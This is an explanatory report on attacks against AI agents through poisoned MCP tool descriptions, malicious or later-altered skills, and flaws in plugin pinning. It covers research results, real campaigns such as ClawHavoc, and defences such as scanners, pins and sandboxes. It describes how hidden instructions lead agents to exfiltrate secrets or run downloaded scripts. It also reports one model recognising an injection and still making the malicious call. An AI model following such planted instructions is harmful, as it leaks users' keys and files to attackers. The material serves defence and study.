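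MCP-ITP, which Li and colleagues published in January 2026, automatically writes malicious tool descriptions. One language model drafts a description, a second tests whether it works, a third checks whether it looks malicious, and the first revises it using their results. They tested the method on the 548 MCPTox cases in which the description of a tool the agent never calls leads it to call the wrong legitimate tool, using 12 settings with models from 2025 or earlier. Compared with handwritten descriptions, the generated ones raised the attack success rate by more than ten percentage points in eight settings, including from 44.8% to 78.4% on DeepSeek-V3. The rate hardly changed on DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

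The paper's headline result is a rise in attack success rate from 48.2% to 84.2% on GPT-3.5-turbo, but the starting figure is doubtful. In MCPTox, handwritten attacks of this kind succeeded on the same model in only 1.2% to 6.8% of cases, depending on the wording, whereas the two papers' figures for the other models differ by at most 11 points. The rise may therefore be much larger than reported, or something in the set-up may have made GPT-3.5-turbo unusually easy to attack.

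### Results on the models of 2026

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models in July 2026. They had the agents carry out their tool calls, which MCPTox did not require. Each agent had access to a folder with a planted secret and to genuine tools that could send data over the internet. The researchers ran a server that recorded any data the agents sent to the attacker's address.

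The researchers used 45 attacks, 26 of them through the main tool description and the rest through other channels, such as notes on parameters or tool results. They ran every attack on every model in 12 set-ups. Eleven used agent frameworks, which are software libraries that developers use to connect a model to tools, and the twelfth used OpenAI's programming interface without a framework. The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 tests (22.9%), excluding errors and unsupported combinations.

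The secret demonstrably reached the researchers' server in only 255 tests, or 2.8%. That figure understates the danger because, in about half of the successes, the agent put the attacker's address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. The researchers had built those tools not to forward anything, but a real attacker would already have had whatever the call contained. These calls count as successes here but as failures in MCPTox, so the rates in the two studies aren't comparable.

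The differences between models were very large.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 34.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

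Newer Claude models were far more resistant than older ones, while Mistral's newer large model was twice as vulnerable as its predecessor and more vulnerable than the small Ministral. Greater capability therefore doesn't consistently make a model more or less vulnerable. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation for the differences is how much each company invested in safety training. Refusals are also no longer rare. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 tests, citing the poisoned description. But in four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model called the text a prompt injection and then made the malicious call anyway.

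A model can also have a low attack success rate for reasons other than resistance to attacks. DeepSeek-R1 was among the most vulnerable models in MCPTox, yet it appears safer here than GPT-5.5. The researchers didn't measure how well the models performed tasks without an attack, so a model that often fails to call tools properly would appear secure. The attacks were also based on published techniques, which the newest models may have seen in training.

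When the researchers repeated the entire experiment, 93.5% of the individual tests had the same outcome, so a description that fails once will usually fail again. A success rate of 1.5% therefore doesn't mean that an attacker needs about 67 attempts with one description. An attacker would do better to try many descriptions on a copy of the agent and publish one that works.

### Frameworks and client applications

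Nine of the 12 set-ups had average success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of all the frameworks and found that each passes tool descriptions to the model without checking them. The other three set-ups had rates outside this range because of features designed for other purposes.

Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6% because it doesn't accept two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 of the 45 attacks. Without the 250 tests this affected, its rate would have been 25%, much like the others. AG2 had a rate of 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks required, although the models still produced them. Smolagents had a rate of 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as code, which may bypass safety training that used ordinary tool lists.

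Although the nine similar set-ups had similar average success rates, the rates for individual models differed between them. The rate for Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 points, and the median variation for a model was 10.2 points. A developer who has chosen a model should therefore test it in the framework that the finished product will use.

Huang and colleagues compared finished applications in a March 2026 paper. They first rated 57 threats to MCP systems, scoring each out of ten for damage, ease of repetition, ease of attack, people affected and ease of discovery. Tool poisoning got 46.5 out of 50, but the researchers assigned the scores themselves and acknowledge that the scores are subjective. Their practical tests are more informative. In November 2025, they tried four poisoned tools on seven applications. In the results, "partial" means that the attack went ahead with warnings or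 limits.

| Application | Reading private files | Logging the user's activity | Creating a deceptive link | Running a downloaded script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
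| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Some of these verdicts are weak evidence about security. Gemini CLI and Claude Code are safe from deceptive links because they run in a text terminal, where the researchers found such links can't appear. Cline and Cursor ran the downloaded script only when "explicitly instructed", so those two results may not show what a description could do on its own.

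Huang and colleagues' experiment can't establish their conclusion that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. Cursor, the clear outlier, used its default mix of models, while Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code all ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those three differed on reading files, so the application has some effect, but the researchers attribute many of the safe results to the model refusing. All seven applications have probably changed since the experiment.

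### Attacks that fade during a long task

MCPTox tested only the model's response to a single request, but agents often make many tool calls in a row. *SEAL*, from October 2026, tested whether a simple attack still works late in a task of 20 rounds, each with one tool call and its result. The malicious tool was presented as a translation utility, and its description included an instruction to call it when a certain piece of corrupted text appeared. The researchers made 19 versions of the task, each with that text in a tool result that the agent encountered in a different round, from the second to the twentieth. They ran each version 20 times.

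They call an attack ε-persistent if, in every round t where the trigger is present,

P(agent calls the malicious tool in round t) ≥ ε

An attack that works 90% of the time in round 2 and never in round 15 is therefore 0-persistent. For most models, the success rate fell to nearly zero in later rounds. The small model Qwen2.5-7B never responded to the trigger, and a larger model from the same family, with 72 billion weights, responded only occasionally in early rounds. A single round with no successes in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 17%, but a series of such rounds is much stronger evidence that the rate is close to zero.

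This suggests that tests with one request overstate how well simple attacks work in long tasks. The result is less reassuring about an instruction that applies to the user's first request, because that attack can succeed before the context grows long. The experiment also required the agent to call the malicious tool, so it doesn't directly measure attacks that misuse a trusted tool. The researchers restored the effect in later rounds with a more elaborate attack.

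### Separating descriptions from instructions

It is hard to defend a model by making it treat tool descriptions only as information, because honest descriptions also contain instructions, such as when to call the tool and what to put in each parameter. Training models to ignore instructions in descriptions, with StruQ and SecAlign, did little to stop ToolHijacker.

Shaikh and Montaruli propose adding a field to MCP that marks text as a description or an instruction. They didn't test this, and attackers would presumably fill in the field for their own tools. A rule that a description may govern only its own tool would address the e-mail attack more directly. Invariant Labs recommends stricter boundaries between servers, which could enforce such a rule. A host could give the model only one server's tools at a time, but this would hinder tasks that combine servers, such as finding a document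 with one and e-mailing it with another.

### Scanning descriptions

Scanners check tool descriptions before the model reads them. Ten days after its first report, Invariant Labs released a standalone scanner, described in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025). Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that flags descriptions containing typical instruction phrases, encoded text or more than 500 characters. It flagged at least one description in 20 of their 45 attacks. It also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, a false-positive rate of 7.2%. The check for instruction phrases caught all 20 attacks, so the other two checks added only false alarms.

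Some of the attacks the scanner missed didn't use the description at all. In others, the instruction was presented as a policy, written in another language or hidden in invisible characters, though no model followed the invisible instructions in any of 209 tests. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned another tool from the same server, for example to recommend it for a different kind of file. Such mentions are a sign of attack but also a normal part of good documentation.

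These false alarms create little work. A user who connects 50 harmless tools would get about four, and someone has to check each only once unless the description changes. The missed attacks are a bigger problem, because attackers can test their wording against a scanner before publishing it. Tencent's scanner AI-Infra-Guard, using o1-mini, detected 17.22% of the handwritten MCPTox descriptions but only 0.96% of those from MCP-ITP. For a second detector, Oracle, the rates were 77.35% and 31.39%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that detectors with stronger models catch more of their descriptions.

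A detector can also examine how a description affects the model's decision. Shaikh and Montaruli cite MindGuard, which does this using the model's attention, or how it weights different parts of the context. MindGuard had a precision of 94–99%, so nearly all its alarms were correct. But it needs access to the model's internals, so it can't work in applications that use a commercial model over the internet.

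### Asking the user

Cursor asked for confirmation in Invariant Labs' first test. The dialog named the tool but didn't show the full contents of the call, even in its extended view, so the user couldn't tell that it included a private key. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop and Cline display all the parameters, but users may have to scroll sideways to read long ones. An attacker can hide stolen data in the part that is out of view.

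Confirmation could work well against the redirected e-mail, because an address is short and the user knows who should get the message. It helps less when the user doesn't understand a call's parameters. It also interrupts every task, and people who have to approve many harmless calls may stop reading them. Huang and colleagues include this habit in their threat model but didn't measure it.

Agno, one of the 12 set-ups that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, can require the user's confirmation before a tool runs. They point out that the user is not told which description prompted the action. A dialog that named the description would be more helpful, but the host would first have to identify it.

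### Limiting what the agent may do

Limiting an agent's permissions can protect files even when nobody recognises the attack. If the agent can't open the folder with the user's keys, no tool description can make it send them. Huang and colleagues warn that Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Langflow could let tools read sensitive files if the user had granted access to those files during set-up. Restricting an agent to the current project's folder would prevent that theft with little downside, although the project may contain secrets of its own.

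Permissions help less when the attack misuses an ability that the agent needs. An e-mail agent must be able to send e-mail, and a list of approved recipients that stopped it from writing to the attacker would also stop it from writing to new customers. Isolating the program that runs a tool also helps only partly. The smolagents framework can run code in an isolated environment, which limits the damage the code can do, but the poisoned description still reaches the model.

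AG2's low attack success rate suggests that restricting outgoing calls could prevent many attacks, since no test in that framework sent anything to the researchers' server. But AG2 might block legitimate calls just as often, a possibility Shaikh and Montaruli can't rule out because they didn't run ordinary tasks for comparison. Pydantic AI's rule against duplicate names has a clearer drawback. Two legitimate servers may both offer a tool called `read_file`, and a user who needs both would have to rename one.

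Developers may have to add such limits themselves for now. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports on these and related weaknesses to four organisations, all of which declined to treat the weaknesses as flaws in their software. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass on MCP information unchanged. Microsoft pointed out that its documentation for AutoGen describes MCP servers as trusted. Deepset, which makes Haystack, expects users to vet servers as they would any outside service, but it agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

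## Tools and skills that are malicious when published or change after approval

Framework makers who tell users to vet an MCP server assume that it won't change afterwards. A user might read a weather tool's description on Monday, find nothing wrong and approve the tool. On Thursday the server can send a new description with instructions for the model to copy private files into one of the tool's parameters. If the host doesn't compare the two descriptions, the user's earlier approval also covers the new one. Security researchers often call this a rug pull.

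The original publisher may not be to blame, since someone else may have bought the server's domain or stolen the publisher's password. A dishonest operator could also send reviewers a harmless description and everyone else a malicious one. Skills have a similar weakness. Hoppe (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* that what an agent reads may change after people review a skill and before the agent runs it.

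### What a review can hold fixed

Software developers deal with unwanted changes by pinning, which means naming an exact version and installing no other. They usually identify the version by a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the contents of the files. Practically any change to the files produces a different fingerprint. If H is the function that computes it, the program installs or runs the files only when

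H(files on this computer) = H(files that someone reviewed)

How much this protects depends on where the tool runs.

| Kind of tool | What the user can pin | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Local MCP server | The program, and any descriptions stored in it | Online services that the program uses |
| Remote MCP server | The descriptions, if the host keeps a copy to compare | The program on the operator's computer, and so the results it returns |
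| Skill stored as files | The instructions and scripts in the folder | Web pages and packages that the instructions refer to |

A remote weather server could start selling its users' locations without changing its description, and no fingerprint taken on the user's side would reveal this.

The table shows what users can pin, but many users don't pin it. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* reports an analysis by Noma Security, the firm that found ContextCrush. Noma considers skills fairly resistant to rug pulls because they are usually static files that the user updates by hand. With local MCP servers, the host often downloads the latest version each time the agent loads. Plugins, which can bundle skills with scripts and MCP servers, are harder to control than single skills. Red Hat (2026) warned in August that plugin updates had neither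 a pinned version nor a content hash, so anyone who reinstalled a plugin got whatever its repository contained that day. A skill in the plugin may also run a script that contacts a server, even though the user approved only the installation.

### ClawHavoc, an attack through a public marketplace

Pinning does not protect against a skill that is malicious from the start. ClawHub is a marketplace for skills that extend OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. In early 2026, Koi Security (2026) checked all 2,857 skills on it and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of these to a single real-world attack campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

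The skills posed as software such as cryptocurrency wallets, video tools and automatic updaters. Their documentation looked professional but included a false requirement to install another program before first use. On Windows, that program recorded keystrokes. On Macs, it was Atomic Stealer, commercial malware that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

It is unclear how often the skills deceived a model rather than a user. The instructions that Koi published are to download a file or paste a script into a terminal, which a person could do as easily as an agent. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same campaign as instructing the agent to fetch and run the malware. If the agent followed the instructions, the attack was poisoning in the wide sense, but if the user did, it was a familiar trick on a person, delivered through a skill. Two of the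 six malicious skills outside the campaign needed neither kind of deception. They did the job they advertised, but their code also opened a connection through which the attacker could control the computer.

By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills in a marketplace that had grown to more than 10,700. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share of the marketplace had fallen from about 12% to under 8%. Koi sells protection against such software, but other companies also found malicious skills. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Bitdefender judged about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed to be malicious, and Trend Micro separately confirmed that skills were spreading Atomic Stealer. These figures count listings and don't show how many people installed them.

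They are also a poor guide to other marketplaces. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) mentions a later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed only 157 as malicious, about 0.16%. Differences in the marketplaces covered and the standard of proof may explain much of the gap.

### A skill that passed review and changed afterwards

In June 2026 the security firm AIR showed how a skill's behavior can change while its files stay the same. Its researchers wrote a skill advertised as a way to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. The skill included an instruction for the agent to set up Stitch by following documentation at a link. The link led to a site that AIR owned, which at first showed the genuine documentation.

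According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR then submitted the skill to a repository with about 36,000 stars, whose maintainers accepted it after a few days, and advertised it on Instagram. Every scanner that AIR tried classified the skill as safe. Once people had installed it, AIR replaced the page behind the link with one containing instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script sent the user's e-mail address to AIR and did nothing else.

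Hoppe checked AIR's account against the submission, the review and the file, all still public on GitHub in September. He found no malicious line in the skill. The author of an honest skill for a new tool might also tell the agent to trust the current documentation, install what is missing and not bother the user with the details. Only the address was wrong, and to notice that, a reviewer would have had to know where Google keeps its documentation. The switch did not change the skill's files, so a fingerprint of them would still have matched.

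AIR says that the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, based on the e-mail addresses it got back. Nobody has confirmed this figure, and AIR was about to launch a marketplace of vetted skills. The method is better established, since The Hacker News notes that real campaigns had for months kept the submitted skill clean and put the harmful part on an outside site.

Even an honest author's skill can change in this way, if a link in it expires and someone else registers the address. Carlini and colleagues found the same weakness in lists of training images. AIR demonstrated it on skills in a project called SkillJacking. Sequoia Capital, an investor in AIR, explains in *Partnering with Air* that AIR itself registered the dead links that the skills used. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that AIR found 925 of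 these skills "had been hijacked". The figure of 134,000 affected agents again comes from AIR.

### Plugin4Shell and the check that was missing

Some marketplaces had already started to pin plugins. They record the fingerprint of the version they reviewed, and the coding agent is supposed to install exactly that version. In September 2026 AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw that defeated this protection in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

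Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the agents requested the pinned version but never checked what they had received. In Git, the system that stores the versions, a repository's owner can give a different version a label identical to the pinned version's fingerprint. Three of the agents installed the labelled version and reported that they had installed the pinned one. Gemini CLI had a related fault with the same result. The remedy is for the agent to compute the fingerprint of the installed files and stop if it differs from the pin.

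An attacker would need to control the plugin's repository, either as its author or by taking it over. The victim wouldn't need to do anything, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When the marketplace approves a new version, the agent can fetch the attacker's files instead of the approved ones.

The risk also depends on where the plugin is stored, because GitHub forbids labels that look like fingerprints, while Bitbucket and privately run servers allow them. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub cited this rule in its reply, and the researchers answered that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. Companies that installed plugins only from GitHub were therefore much less exposed than the headlines implied, at least to the version of the flaw in the first three agents.

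AIR had working exploits for all four agents in May and told the companies in June. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published, and Google is retiring Gemini CLI without fixing it. AIR argues in *Plugin4Shell* that no marketplace can fix the flaw, because the missing check belongs in the agent on the user's computer.

Plugin4Shell is also a researchers' demonstration. AIR argues that it has proven a complete attack chain, because SkillJacking showed that takeovers are possible at scale and Plugin4Shell gets around the pin. But AIR tested the two parts separately, and taking over a dead link isn't necessarily the same as taking over the repository of a plugin that someone maintains.

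### TrustFall and programs that start before the model

TrustFall, which the security firm Adversa AI published in May 2026, resembles a poisoned tool attack. A developer downloads an unfamiliar project and opens it with a coding agent. The project contains a settings file that names an MCP server, and the agent starts that server as soon as the developer confirms that the folder is trustworthy. The server can be any program, and it runs with all the developer's permissions.

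Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* lists Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI as affected. All four ask for confirmation, with "yes" as the default. Gemini CLI shows the names of the servers it is about to start, whereas Copilot CLI doesn't mention servers. An earlier version of Claude Code's dialog warned that the project could run code, and it gave the developer the option to trust the folder with MCP switched off. Anthropic later removed that option.

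The harm occurs before the model processes any text. The program would still start if the developer replaced the model with one that ignored every instruction. TrustFall is therefore a compromise of ordinary software and not poisoning of a model, even under the wide definition. In the AGENTS.md attack, by contrast, the agent had to read the planted file and act on it. A server started through TrustFall could later poison the model by sending it a malicious tool description, but an attacker who can already read every file on the computer has little reason to do so.

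A rule that a project may not start its own servers helps protect against TrustFall. Training a model to resist malicious instructions gives no protection, and neither does scanning tool descriptions. Claude Code lets a company impose such a rule on all its developers, though Adversa's technical chief says he has seldom seen companies use it.

Anthropic rejected the report, arguing that a user who trusts a folder has consented to everything in it. Adversa accepts that principle but doubts that the dialog tells people what they are agreeing to. Anthropic's position is harder to defend when Claude Code runs on a server that automatically tests proposed changes to a project, because no dialog appears. An outsider can propose a change that includes a malicious settings file, and the program specified in that file can then access the server's passwords and keys. Adversa demonstrated this with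 a program that sent the server's settings to an outside address.

### Pins, signatures and alerts

A pin that the agent verifies would have stopped Plugin4Shell and would stop a local MCP server from changing unnoticed. It would not have stopped AIR's Stitch skill, because the page that changed was outside the pinned files. A company could copy the linked pages into the skill's folder and pin them too, but the copied instructions would slowly go out of date.

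A digital signature lets anyone check that a text came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. If someone takes over a server but not its publisher's key, the host can reject the new descriptions. Like the MCP Registry's ownership checks, signatures don't protect against a dishonest publisher. The people behind ClawHavoc, for example, could have signed all 335 skills. A reviewer's signature on one exact version gives more protection, but it works much like a pin and also fails if the agent doesn't check it.

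Remote servers can't be pinned completely, so the host should at least detect changes to what they send. A dishonest operator has no reason to use MCP's notification for changed tools, so the host has to store a fingerprint of each tool's description and check it every time the server sends its tool list. If the fingerprint differs, the host can withhold the tool until someone reviews the new text.

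When the host alerts a user that a tool has changed, the user has to judge the change. With 50 tools that each change once a month, a user would see 600 alerts a year, nearly all of them for corrected spelling or a new parameter. The host could reduce the work by showing only the altered words, which would make a new sentence about e-mail in a weather tool's description easy to notice.

Approvals tied to a fingerprint can also last too long. Palo Alto Networks' *Trust and Remove Trusted Skills* describes a product in which a company approves the exact fingerprint of a skill. Any change to the skill changes the fingerprint, so the skill needs a new approval. But an unchanged skill automatically passes all later scans, even if they find a serious fault. The old approval therefore still applies when a better scanner catches something the first reviewer missed.

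### Running a skill in isolation before installing it

Attackers can evade scanners that only read a skill's files by disguising the text and code. Ji and colleagues therefore built SkillDetonate, which runs the skill in a sandbox (an environment isolated from the rest of the computer) and records what happens.

1. An ordinary agent in the sandbox carries out the skill's instructions. If the skill writes further instructions while it runs, the agent receives those as well.
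2. When the agent or a script opens a file that normally contains secrets, SkillDetonate supplies a unique marker in place of the contents.
3. It follows the marker through files, programs and the agent's own output, and flags the skill if the marked data goes to an address that isn't on an approved list.
4. It also flags a skill that writes outside permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source.

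Tracking the data matters because many harmless skills both open a settings file and use the internet. When the researchers turned off the markers, SkillDetonate detected about as many malicious skills, but its false-positive rate rose from 2% to 16%.

The main test used 150 synthetic malicious skills, each in its original form and two disguised forms. SkillDetonate detected 96.7% of the 450 versions. With a further disguise from another research group, the average fell to 94.8%. On 622 real malicious skills, again in three forms, SkillDetonate detected 87.3%.

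SkillDetonate's detection rate for real skills is probably too high. The researchers left out 81 of the collection's 703 skills because they couldn't reproduce those skills' effects in a single Linux sandbox. A marketplace would have to judge those skills too, so the result seems more likely to be an upper limit than the lower limit the researchers argue it is. If SkillDetonate missed all 81, its detection rate would be about 77%.

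Most of the misses happened because the agent read the malicious instruction and didn't follow it, so there was nothing to observe. A more obedient agent on a user's computer might follow it. Other skills were missed because they needed an online account or a server that no longer existed. An attacker could also write a skill that does nothing malicious when it detects a sandbox.

The 2% false-positive rate comes from only 150 harmless test items, which seem to be 50 skills in three forms each. Three false alarms out of 150 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.4% to 6%, and the range is wider if the three forms of a skill tend to give the same result. Suppose the rate is 2%. In a marketplace like ClawHub in mid-February, with 824 malicious skills among 10,700, SkillDetonate would catch about 720 and raise about 200 false alarms. In a marketplace with 157 malicious skills among 100,000,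 it would catch about 137 and raise nearly 2,000 false alarms. Reviewers could still check 2,000 skills by hand, which they couldn't do with 100,000.

Each sandbox test takes about two and a half minutes, so a single machine would need 19 days to test all 10,700 skills. That is practical for a marketplace that tests each skill once. But one test before publication would probably have cleared AIR's Stitch skill, because its link still led to genuine documentation at the time. Ji and colleagues suggest recomputing a skill's fingerprint each time before it is used, which would detect altered files but not an altered web page. Repeating the sandbox test at intervals could detect such a change after it happened. Users who had already installed the skill would remain exposed until the next test, and for longer if the marketplace could not disable their copies.
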